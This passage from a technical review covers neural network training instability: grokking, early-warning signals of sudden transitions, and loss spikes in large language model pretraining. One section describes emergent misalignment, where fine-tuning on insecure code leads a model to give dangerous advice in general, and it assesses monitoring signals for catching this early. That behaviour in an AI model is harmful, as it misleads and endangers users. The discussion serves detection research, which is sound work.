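Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When almost all the gradients vanish, this average shrinks towards zero. Eventually a few examples drop back below the limit and their gradients return. Adam divides them by this tiny average and takes a large step, and the loss spikes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this step was typically about 50 times larger than the one before.

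These spikes can help or harm. In modular division, Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy stepped up at each one. Barron and colleagues compared the standard loss with their corrected version in two other settings:

| Task | Weight decay | Standard loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, modulo 31 | Yes | 94% test accuracy | 100% |
| a² + b², modulo 97 | No | Fell from 61% to 23% at one spike | Rose smoothly to 85% |

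They think the spikes helped in Thilak and colleagues' networks because those networks rescaled their activations before the output layer. With this rescaling, larger weights do not change the output, but they make each step smaller relative to the weights. Each spike enlarged the weights, so it effectively lowered the learning rate. If they are right, a developer could get the same benefit by lowering the learning rate on purpose.

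Liu and colleagues found that on more practical tasks the rounding error can make the weights grow quickly without any visible spike in the loss, so a smooth loss curve does not rule the error out.

### Predicting grokking from early instability

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treated early oscillations in the training loss as a sign that a network would later generalise, rather than as a warning that it would fail to. They trained small transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they filtered the slow trend out of the training loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. Across the settings, this energy showed a similar pattern to validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

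A resemblance between two patterns is weak evidence for a forecast. Notsawo and colleagues gave no threshold or false-alarm rate in their main comparison, and they noted that large learning rates increase oscillation without producing grokking. Because they varied the learning rate, the energy may partly have reflected which settings were suitable, and a developer could learn that from a few trial runs.

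Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasts of grokking more strictly on 466 runs, with the oscillation measure among the baselines. On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms (predictions of generalisation in runs that never generalise) to 5% or less, because some runs that could never generalise showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising. On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, with no false alarms, but it stopped working when Howe changed the training method.

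Another signal is how much the order of the data matters. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updates the network on mini-batch A and then B, restores the original weights, updates it on B and then A, and measures the distance between the two resulting sets of weights. In a flat region, the order makes no difference. The distance rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a bracket-counting task. On a task of turning commands into actions, 12 runs grokked, and Xu detected a rise in 11 of them, each time before grokking.

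Disturbances that increased the distance made grokking happen about 32% sooner on the commands and 50% sooner on the brackets. Gradient disparity also compares mini-batches, but Forouzesh and Thiran used a rise in it as a reason to stop training. A developer who sees growing conflict between mini-batches would therefore need to know whether it is speeding up grokking or is a reason to stop.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes runs that never grokked. Its signal, which measures how strongly recent updates concentrate in a few directions, appeared in all 12 grokking runs and only 1 of 24 others. But the paper calculates the size of the change by comparing early training with the period after grokking, so the result shows that the runs differ but not how early the signal could have predicted grokking.

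### ILDR

The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is a signal from Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*. It uses the network's internal representation of each held-out example, taken just before the output layer:

ILDR = average squared distance between class centres ÷ average squared distance of examples from their own class centre

If class centres are 4 apart on this measure and examples are 2 from their own centre, ILDR is 2. It rises as examples in the same class move closer together and the classes move apart. The alarm triggers when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

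In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm came an average of 950 steps before validation accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. A drop in the size of the weights came an average of 450 steps after that point. A running average of the gradients was early in three runs and late in five.

ILDR's advantage depends on the task. In a harder problem about permutations, ILDR was 14,800 steps early, but the other two signals were each more than 12,000 steps early. ILDR's lead disappeared with more training data. It was 3,400 steps early when the network trained on 20% of all possible sums, 500 steps early at 30%, 500 steps late at 40%, and neither early nor late at 50%.

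Golwala also used the alarm to stop training, after a further 200 steps. The reported mean saving is 18.6%, but this counts from the alarm and leaves out the extra 200 steps. Including them gives the savings in the fourth column, which average 14.4%:

| Step of grokking | Step of alarm | Reported saving | Saving at the actual stop | Accuracy at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 4,000 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 35.2% |
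| 5,200 | 4,000 | 23.1% | 19.2% | 31.6% |
| 5,100 | 4,400 | 13.7% | 9.8% | 36.5% |
| 5,900 | 3,900 | 33.9% | 30.5% | 7.1% |
| 3,700 | 3,500 | 5.4% | 0% | 99.3% |

Only one run stopped with a good model, and stopping there saved no training. The run that saved the most training ended with the worst model. ILDR would be more useful for deciding when to continue a run that ordinary early stopping was about to end.

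Calculating ILDR every 100 steps also added 41% to training time, far more than early stopping saved. Calculating it every 500 steps added 8.25%, but could delay detection by half of the average lead.

Golwala did not report a false-alarm rate for runs that never generalise. ILDR also needs labelled held-out data, so validation loss is the natural alternative, but it was not among the signals compared. In Thilak and colleagues' run, validation loss also changed direction and might have given some warning with almost no extra computation.

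### Telling harmful instability from helpful

Recovery is the most obvious difference between a catapult and a divergence, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. In the invented example above, the loss rises for four steps, just as it would in a run about to diverge. Curvature would show the difference sooner, because in a catapult it starts to fall while the loss is still rising. Recovery also does not guarantee good generalisation. Barron and colleagues' runs with weight decay recovered from repeated spikes but still ended with lower test accuracy than runs without spikes.

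The duration of the instability is an even weaker guide to generalisation. A catapult ends within a few steps, while oscillation at the edge of stability can continue for most of a successful run. For oscillation, the test is whether the loss, averaged over many steps, keeps falling.

A developer can investigate the cause of oscillations by returning to a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. If the oscillations stop, large steps were probably producing them. Such oscillations are not a sign of memorisation, and removing them could make the final model worse, as in the curve-fitting example.

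Label noise is probably the best guide to whether longer training will improve generalisation. Every label in the modular arithmetic tasks was correct, and one simple rule fitted them all, so the network could still learn that rule after memorising the labels. When many labels are wrong, no such rule fits them all, and a rise in test error is more likely to be permanent. This is only a tendency, since Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks fitted random labels with almost no harm.

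When spikes appear late in training, in a network that already fits its data, the developer can test for rounding error more directly by repeating that stretch from a checkpoint with the loss calculated in 64-bit precision. If the spikes disappear, rounding caused them, and the developer can correct the calculation without ending the run.

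## How early in a run can failure be predicted?

A developer can usually tell within an epoch that a network is failing to learn its training data. Failures that begin after a stretch of normal training are much harder to predict, and some sudden changes may give no warning.

### Forecasts from the first few epochs

Naik and colleagues tested early prediction on 23,788 training runs. They used three kinds of network: ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler design without convolutions. They trained each kind on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The runs differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether the network used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs within each mini-batch.

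Besides training loss and training accuracy, they recorded three measurements from inside the network. The first was the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over a large sample of weights:

signal-to-noise ratio = size of the average gradient ÷ standard deviation of the gradient

If a weight's gradient averages 0.2 over the mini-batches and has a standard deviation of 0.4, its ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.5. A low ratio means the mini-batches push the weight in conflicting directions. The researchers also recorded how much the overall size of the weights had grown since the start of training. They measured the share of inactive units in the layer before the output once, in epoch 2.

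A run counted as failed if its loss diverged or its final test accuracy was below a threshold set in advance. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds were about half the accuracy of a well-tuned run. On Fashion-MNIST, which is easier, they were closer to a well-tuned run's accuracy.

The predictor was a set of gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees. It used the measurements and the four settings of the run, and they tested it on the 20% of configurations that they had set aside at the start:

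| Network and data | Threshold | Share that failed | ROC-AUC, 1 epoch | ROC-AUC, 5 epochs | Precision, 5 epochs | Recall, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45% | 37.0% | 0.993 | 0.993 | 95.7% | 93.4% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 34.4% | 0.986 | 0.991 | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 32.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 29.5% | 0.988 | 0.991 | 92.6% | 94.4% |
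| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 78% | 30.3% | 0.986 | 0.993 | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 21.7% | 0.993 | 0.997 | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Waiting until five epochs instead of predicting after one helped only a little. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the published figures imply that missed failures fell from 27 to 19 of 289, while false alarms rose from 10 to 12.

Forecasts of final accuracy were also good after one epoch, explaining 84% to 97% of the variation between runs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average error was 4.5 percentage points after one epoch and 3.2 after five. Guessing the average accuracy every time would have given an error of 26.9 points.

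Much of this came from information that developers already have. In the same case, adding the four settings to the loss and accuracy curves cut the average error from about 7.5 points to 4.0. The learning rate and batch size alone give a good idea of whether a run will be stable, and a developer knows both before training begins.

Naik and colleagues also measured how much gradient and weight measurements improve predictions from the curves when the predictor does not know the settings. Adding them reduced the average error for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points, a useful improvement. But across all six combinations of network and data, ROC-AUC rose by only 0.0018 to 0.0206, both for predicting failure and for predicting which runs would finish in the better half. Every gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, though the smallest were too small to matter in practice.

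Very few of the failures in these tests were divergences. In total, 1,893 runs diverged, but most did so during the first epoch, before the predictor had any data. The sizes of the test sets imply that only 7 of the roughly 1,370 failures in the five-epoch tests were runs that diverged later. The others finished with low test accuracy.

Most of the failed runs had probably not learned their training data. The change in training accuracy over the first five epochs was by far the most informative measurement, and a network that is memorising its data has a high training accuracy. A ResNet-18 that overfitted CIFAR-10 would probably still finish above 45% accuracy and count as a success, so the results give little evidence about whether early instability predicts a large generalisation gap.

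The 19 missed failures are more relevant to that question. Most of these runs looked moderately successful for five epochs, then either levelled off just below the threshold or fell towards chance accuracy. A warning after five epochs would have come before the failure was apparent, but the predictor did not give one.

The predictor also needs thousands of earlier runs to learn from. Naik and colleagues tested whether a predictor trained on one network or dataset would work on another, this time to predict which runs would finish in the better half. It worked very well between the two convolutional networks, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.979. On CIFAR-10, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.716 when they applied a predictor trained on ResNet-18 runs to the MLP. When only the dataset changed, it ranged from 0.869 to 0.945. A developer training one very large model has no comparable collection of finished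 runs, and nobody has tested these predictors on such a model or on training much longer than 15 epochs.

### Sensitivity at the start of training

Naik and colleagues never repeated a configuration with a different seed, so their data cannot separate the effect of the settings from the effect of chance. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, in *The Butterfly Effect*, a paper from the 2025 ICML conference, measured how long a small accident can still change where a run ends up. Their experiment had four steps:

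1. Train a network up to a chosen moment.
2. Copy it, and change the weights of the copy slightly.
3. Finish training both networks with the same random choices, such as the order of the data.
4. Measure the barrier between the two final networks, which is how much the loss rises when their weights are mixed.

A high barrier means that the two runs have reached separate solutions. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to cause a high barrier. Early in training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights was enough. Sensitivity to such small changes then fell rapidly within the first 2% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% as large as the initial weights, made the two networks reach separate solutions.

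In a 15-epoch run, the first 2% is less than a third of an epoch. If Naik and colleagues' networks behave similarly, even their earliest forecasts came after the most sensitive period, which may partly explain why they were so accurate. A forecast made at the first step would have to predict the outcome for a network whose final solution could still depend on one weight.

It might still hold, because a different solution is not necessarily a worse one. Two networks separated by a high barrier can have the same test accuracy, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that less similar networks tended to make better ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. But the BERT models that Juneja and colleagues grouped by barriers differed in out-of-distribution accuracy, so which solution a network reaches does matter for some failures.

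Larger batches, wider networks and warm-up (starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually) made training less sensitive. Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. No combination removed the sensitivity at the start of training. Weight decay often helps networks generalise even though it made training more sensitive, so this kind of stability is different from generalisation.

Networks can still be in the sensitive period after a lot of training. Longer pretraining made ResNet-50 image networks more stable in fine-tuning, but it made the language models BERT and OLMo less stable on some tasks. For vision transformers, extra pretraining on ImageNet lowered stability in fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 by a factor of about ten. Altıntaş and colleagues hypothesise that the models had overfitted their pretraining data, in which case sensitivity at the start of fine-tuning might be a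 sign of overfitting.

### Critical slowing down

Even a run that is no longer sensitive to small chance events can change suddenly much later, as in grokking. Scientists who study climate and ecosystems have a general warning sign for sudden changes, called critical slowing down. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

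The one-weight model of the edge of stability also shows why. With some random noise at each step, the distance x of the weight from its resting point follows

new x = (1 − ηa) × x + noise

where a is the curvature and η the learning rate, as before. The equation is linear, so for a real network it is accurate only close to the resting point, where the disturbances are small. Each step multiplies a disturbance by 1 − ηa. If the noise has variance v, the variance of x settles at

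variance of x = v ÷ (1 − (1 − ηa)²)

As the curvature falls towards zero, 1 − ηa approaches 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, this is what happens:

| Curvature a | 1 − ηa | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The weight recovers more slowly and fluctuates more widely. The correlation between one value of x and the next equals 1 − ηa, so it also rises towards 1. Someone who can observe x but not measure the curvature could use any of these signs to tell that the resting point is becoming less stable.

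This works for gradual transitions, in which the old state weakens before a new one replaces it, but an abrupt transition may give no warning. Suppose random shocks keep shaking a ball at the bottom of a valley, and a ridge separates it from a second valley. An unusually strong series of shocks may carry the ball over the ridge even though its valley never became flatter. In that case there is no slowing down and no growth in the fluctuations beforehand, so more measurements would not help. Some large jumps do give a warning, but only when the valley flattens before the ball leaves it.

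In neural network training, a developer who relied on recovery time alone could mistake an ordinary learning-rate schedule for an approaching transition. Suppose the curvature a stays at 1 and the developer lowers the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01. Then 1 − ηa rises from 0.9 to 0.99, as it would if the valley had become ten times flatter. The fluctuations would shrink, however, because smaller steps also reduce the noise.

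Growing fluctuations are ambiguous too. If ηa is 1.99, then 1 − ηa is −0.99 and the variance is again 50, but this time because the learning rate is almost too large for the curvature, as at the edge of stability. The correlation between successive values distinguishes the two cases, since it is close to 1 in a flattening valley and close to −1 when the steps overshoot.

None of these signs shows whether the new state will be better or worse. A network may slow down either before it learns to generalise or before it stops generalising.

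### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, apply this idea to a network's losses on individual examples. They record the loss on each example in a fixed set, called the probe set, at regular intervals. They then calculate the covariance of every pair of losses over a sliding window of recent measurements, which gives a matrix with one row and one column for each example. The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

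The eigenvalues of the matrix measure how strongly the losses fluctuate in each of several independent patterns. If all the losses fluctuate separately and by the same amount, the eigenvalues are equal. If many losses move together, one eigenvalue becomes much larger than the others. The method's main signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the eigenvalues. A second measure estimates how many patterns are active:

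participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of squared eigenvalues)

Here is an invented example with three probe examples, each of whose losses has a variance of 1:

| Correlation between losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average loss could be the same in all three rows. The signal also depends on the size of the fluctuations. If the variances in the second row were ten times larger, the spectral heat capacity would be 50 instead of 0.5. A change in learning rate might therefore change the signal even if the relationship between the losses stayed the same.

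An early warning can be expected because a new ability affects many examples at once. Before the network has the ability, training may already be nudging the weights back and forth along the direction that leads to it. The losses on the relevant examples would then rise and fall together before any of them had fallen much. Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives an early warning of gradual transitions, through critical slowing down, but the proof does not extend to every abrupt jump.

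They tested the method in four settings, including grokking, deep linear networks (which are simple enough to analyse mathematically) and the formation of induction heads. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help the model predict that the same word will follow it again. Language models acquire these heads fairly suddenly during training.

The fourth was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may also give dangerous advice about unrelated matters. The model has failed to generalise as the developer wanted, but the training loss doesn't show this because the model is doing well on its narrow task.

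The method detected transitions early in all four settings without special tuning. But in each one, Hennick and Corlouer already knew that a transition would happen, and they compared its timing with the signal's. This shows that the signal can come first, but not how often it would appear in a run where nothing important was about to happen. A skill that a network learns gradually could also make many losses move together.

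The test on emergent misalignment is promising because other alarms have been late. The alarm in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* had a mean lead of only 0.4 training steps. A lead of even a few hundred steps would give the developer time to inspect the model before the behaviour was established.

The choice of probe examples limits what the method can find. If a developer fine-tunes a model on code and uses only coding questions as probes, the losses on these questions may move together as the model learns the task, but they may not show that its medical advice is becoming dangerous. A small random sample covers most of what a network could learn on simple tasks like modular arithmetic, but no small sample covers most of what a large language model could learn. The developer therefore has to think of the possible failure beforehand and include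 examples of it. Detecting a shortcut from changes in a model's answers also requires this.

When the signal does appear, the developer can learn something about its cause from the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, which identifies the probe examples that are moving together. If those examples are the questions about medicine, the developer has good reason to test the model's medical advice. The method also takes little compute, since it requires only the network's losses on the probe set and no extra training.

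### Clusters in a network's representations

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) describes a signal that doesn't require labels or a list of likely failures. The method adds a small component to sort the network's internal representations of its inputs into a fixed number of clusters, without affecting the network's own training. A high value of the component's precision setting, β, corresponds to tight clusters and a low value to broad ones.

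While β is low, the best fit puts all the cluster centres at the same point. They begin to separate when β passes a critical value:

critical β = 1 ÷ largest variance of the representations in any direction

If the largest variance is 4, the critical value is 0.25. A β of 0.1 is 0.4 times the critical value, so the centres stay together. They separate at a β of 0.5, which is twice the critical value. Yang uses the ratio of β to the critical value as the signal. Both values change during training, because the component adjusts β while the network changes its representations.

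Close to the critical value, the distance x between the centres roughly follows

rate of change of x = (β − critical β) × x − cx³ + noise

where c is a positive constant that stops x from growing without limit. Below the critical value, any small separation shrinks, and it shrinks more and more slowly as β gets closer, which is critical slowing down again. Just above the critical value, a separation grows, but very slowly at first. If β is 0.01 above it, a tiny separation takes about 460 units of time to grow a hundredfold. There can therefore be a long delay between the moment when the old state becomes unstable and the moment when anybody can see a change.

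Yang uses this delay to explain grokking. In transformers learning modular addition, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, but test accuracy did not jump until about step 8,900. The ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs of the main experiment, including three without weight decay that had still not generalised after 50,000 steps. The crossing would have wrongly predicted generalisation in those three runs, which ended with the highest ratios.

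Yang suggests combining the signal with the weight decay, which strongly affects the length of the delay:

| Weight decay | Average step at which the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |

These delays are proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. But the ratio passed 1 at almost the same step whatever the weight decay was, so the signal adds very little to a forecast that a developer could make from the weight decay alone, before training begins. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also found that weight decay controls whether a network memorises, generalises or collapses. Verma tracks these changes with two measurements that take little compute, which are how similar the attention heads are and how much they differ in how widely they spread their attention.

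Yang's tests on image networks are closer to an ordinary warning. They used DINO, a method in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures by matching the outputs of a "teacher", a slowly changing average of its own earlier versions. Yang trained one healthy network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and several others with one part of the method changed. Yang counted the signal as different once the logarithm of the ratio was 0.5 away from its value in the healthy run. Cluster accuracy, which measures how well the network's clusters match the true classes, counted as different once it was 5% away from the healthy run's.

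| Change to training | Signal differs | Cluster accuracy differs | Final cluster accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (healthy run) | – | – | about 55% |
| No sharpening of the teacher's outputs | Epoch 2 | Epoch 10 | about 25% |
| Batches of 32 instead of 256 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 10 | about 70% |

An unusual ratio appeared about eight epochs before a serious failure in one run and about eight epochs before a clear improvement in another. A developer who stopped every run with an unusual ratio would have stopped the best of the three runs. Two other changes made the network collapse from the start, so there was no lead time to measure.

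In a second experiment, Yang trained a network normally on CIFAR-100 for two epochs and then changed the method. When the teacher began to copy the network at every step instead of averaging it, the logarithm of the ratio jumped from 6.22 to 8.12 within one batch. The training loss also began to swing between 6.93 and 0.16, so a developer could have noticed the problem without the new signal. A separate change, to smaller batches, tested the signal better. After 25 batches, the signal differed from the healthy run by 0.50, while the loss differed by only 0.06, which is within its normal variation.

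These lead times are weak evidence, since Yang ran each condition with a single seed and chose the thresholds after seeing the results. A second healthy run might also have differed from the first by 0.5. Yang acknowledges both problems and says the signal needs to be tested over many seeds and its false alarms counted. The comparison also requires a healthy run of the same kind, which a developer training a new model may not have.

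The "lottery" claim in the title is better supported, with results from three seeds, but it concerns a different question. Yang trained sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. For each feature, Yang measured purity, the share of its 100 most strongly activating words that belonged to the same part of speech. Features in the top tenth for purity after 5% of training averaged 0.82 at the end, and those in the bottom tenth averaged 0.47. For randomly chosen words, purity would be about 0.22.

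The correlation between the early and final rankings was only 0.41, so early purity was far from decisive. Still, the result suggests that some details of what a network learns are partly settled very early, long before they are fully formed. It does not show that the same is true of generalisation.

### Collapse after grokking

Failures that occur latest in training leave the most time for a warning. Prakash and Martin call the late loss of test accuracy in their digit-recognition network "anti-grokking". They also found it in a transformer that learned modular addition, generalised, and then fell back to chance on the test data while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Nobody could have seen the problem from the training accuracy of either network, and anyone making a forecast from the first few epochs would have had to predict a failure that came long after the network first generalised.

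Their proposed signal comes from the weights. They shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix at random, calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its transpose, and compare these with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent random numbers. For a matrix with N rows and M columns whose entries have variance 1, and after division by N, nearly all the eigenvalues should lie in the range

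(1 − √(M/N))² to (1 + √(M/N))²

With 400 rows and 100 columns, the range is 0.25 to 2.25, so an eigenvalue of 6 would be far outside it. Prakash and Martin call such outliers correlation traps.

Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged but keeps their values. An outlier that remains after shuffling must therefore come from the values themselves, for example from a few extremely large weights. A network that has started to store details of particular training examples would plausibly have such weights, although large weights can have other causes.

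A second signal comes from the original, unshuffled matrix. Its largest eigenvalues often follow a power law, in which the number of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means that very large eigenvalues are more common. In the digit-recognition network, the collapse came with correlation traps and an α below 2. Other measures proposed for tracking grokking showed when the network began to generalise but not when it stopped.

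In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) developed the traps into a general method for detecting when overfitting begins. The method's main advantage is that it needs no training or test data. Somebody who downloads a finished model could check its weights for traps, and a developer could check every saved checkpoint.

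A developer with a test set needs this warning less. Anti-grokking is a loss of accuracy on data of the same kind as the training data, so ordinary evaluation reveals it as soon as it begins, and the checkpoint with the best score is still available. The traps could save computation in a run like the digit-recognition one only if they appeared clearly before test accuracy peaked.

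## What happens when a large language model's training becomes unstable?

Prakash and Martin could train their digit-recognition network for ten million steps because it was tiny. Pretraining a large language model, the first stage in which it learns to predict text, can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so developers rarely repeat it.

A language model usually sees most of its pretraining text only once, so the training loss on each batch is close to a test on unseen text, and the generalisation gap is usually small. A loss spike in pretraining is mainly a failure to optimise, and the loss curve shows it at once. It might still be a warning if the model never fully recovers, or if a small disturbance comes before a much larger one.

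### Why the loss spikes

Many spikes begin with numbers called logits. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the output logit, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Attention heads also use the softmax formula. A head compares a "query" for the current token with a "key" for each earlier token to produce an attention logit, and the softmax turns these logits into shares of attention. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the weights grow until the logits are 20, 10 and 0, the first token gets more than 99.99%. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest attention logit can grow steadily, often almost linearly, until attention is too concentrated and the gradient spikes.

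The optimiser can cause output logits to grow. For any example, the gradients for the output logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent does not change the average of the output layer's weights across the vocabulary. Adam does, because it rescales each weight's update separately. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are 2, −1 and −1, and Adam divides them by 2, 1 and 0.5. The results, 1, −1 and −2, no longer sum to zero. Over many steps, the average logit can drift a long way.

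In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But large models usually do most of their calculations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1.5, their probabilities are 62% and 38%. After a drift of 300 the logits should be 302 and 301.5, but bfloat16 rounds both to 302, so the probabilities become equal.

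*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tests this explanation on models with 28 million parameters, trained on about 28 times the compute-optimal amount of text. Runs with the output layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first, and runs with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later. With a 32-bit output layer, training stayed stable for all five random seeds. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

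The loss itself was a much later warning sign. In a larger experiment, two models with 404 million parameters had almost the same loss for most of their training. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose without recovering. These experiments used unusually high learning rates to make small models fail the way large ones do, so they don't show how often this happens at ordinary settings.

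The data can also trigger a spike. Engineers working on Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT, two large language models from 2022, dealt with spikes by hand. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, the standard remedies at the time were to go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip the data near the spike or adjust the learning rate. But when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not return, so a batch triggers a spike only when the model is in a particular state.

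Newer experiments gave similar results. In small models prone to fast spikes, skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. Excluding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss from training removed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

### Recent runs and their repairs

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the most detailed account of repairing unstable training. The OLMo team's previous open model, OLMo-0424, had frequent loss spikes and even more frequent spikes in the gradient norm. Large gradient spikes often came before loss spikes, and the gradient norm grew slowly over the whole run as the spikes became more common. Bigger models spiked more often, and the team concluded that training at larger scales would eventually diverge.

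The batches where spikes occurred contained many long, repeated sequences of tokens. The same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not another. Even so, filtering out documents with 32 or more repetitions in a row, and ignoring any remaining repetitions when calculating the loss, removed many of the gradient spikes, though it did not reduce the slow growth.

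For that, the team had to change the model. To compare versions they used a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. These are three of their comparisons:

| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of initial weights in every layer | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Normalising each block's outputs, and the queries and keys | 0.108 | 0.069 |
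| No weight decay on token embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The starting scores differ because each experiment had its own baseline. For the first, the team shortened the warm-up to provoke spikes quickly.

Token embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Weight decay had been shrinking these embeddings. Because the model then normalises them, halving an embedding roughly doubles its gradient.

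The team also lowered Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which made the gradient norm settle sooner and stay lower. But in Thilak and colleagues' small networks, raising ε prevented instability, so a fix for one cause of spikes may be wrong for another.

The team also added z-loss, a small penalty on large output logits introduced with PaLM. Two implementations that should have calculated the penalty identically gave different gradients, probably because of rounding. The team saw no effect on the main loss or on benchmarks, but to be safe they abandoned the affected branch and retrained from the point where the two had diverged.

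OLMo 2 trained without the earlier instability. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a modified training run of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that also had no significant spikes in the loss or gradient norm. Small models spike less anyway, so this run is weaker evidence that the repairs work than a stable run of a larger model would be.

A slowly rising gradient norm does not always mean that training is becoming less stable. In the *K2-V2* run, the norm rose gradually until about halfway through training and then fell. The loss spikes were concentrated in the first 40% of the run, especially the first 20%, even when the engineers counted spikes on branches they later abandoned. An alarm based on the upward trend in gradient norm would have given stronger warnings as the spikes became rarer.

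Normalising queries and keys is a common defence against large attention logits. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an earlier model in the OLMo family, reports that this normalisation prevented a large gradient spike and slightly improved the training loss, but cut training speed by almost 10%. However, OLMo 3 normalises the queries of all the heads in a layer together, and likewise the keys, so a few heads can still grow while the others shrink.

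*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes unstable training in a language model that also predicts broader "concepts". With OLMo 3's normalisation, attention logits kept growing, a few heads came to dominate, and eventually the gradient norm spiked. The logits also grew in an ordinary model trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Normalising each head separately suppressed this growth. The developers still used the less stable version in their main experiments so that they could compare their results fairly with OLMo 3's.

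Another defence is to shrink the weights directly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a large run that used QK-Clip, a method associated with the Kimi K2 model. After each update, the software checks the largest attention logit in every head and, if it is above a threshold, scales down the weights that produce that head's queries and keys. For example, if the threshold is 100 and a head's largest logit reaches 400, halving both sets of weights cuts the logits to a quarter, which brings the largest back to 100.

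In Motif 3, as in many recent models, several attention heads share one set of keys. In early tests, clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they had almost vanished. The team had to change how it divided the shrinkage between queries and keys. An automatic repair can therefore cause damage of its own that the attention logits would not reveal.

### Do spikes leave lasting damage?

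OLMo-0424 spiked throughout its training, yet its benchmark results were within the expected range for the computation it used. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 over ten benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for OLMo-0424. But it also used 1.8 times as much computation and different data, so the improvement can't be attributed to stability.

By contrast, the two PolyPythias runs with loss spikes both ended with lower accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues classed these 410-million-parameter runs as outliers because their final accuracy on four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their accuracy had dropped suddenly during training. The spikes and the lower accuracy could share a cause, since the weights had begun to behave unusually long before accuracy fell.

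None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes had loss spikes, but benchmark accuracy also fell at each of these sizes somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, most of all in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link the decline to "saturation", in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the output layer's task. The decline occurred with every seed, so comparing seeds would not have revealed it either.

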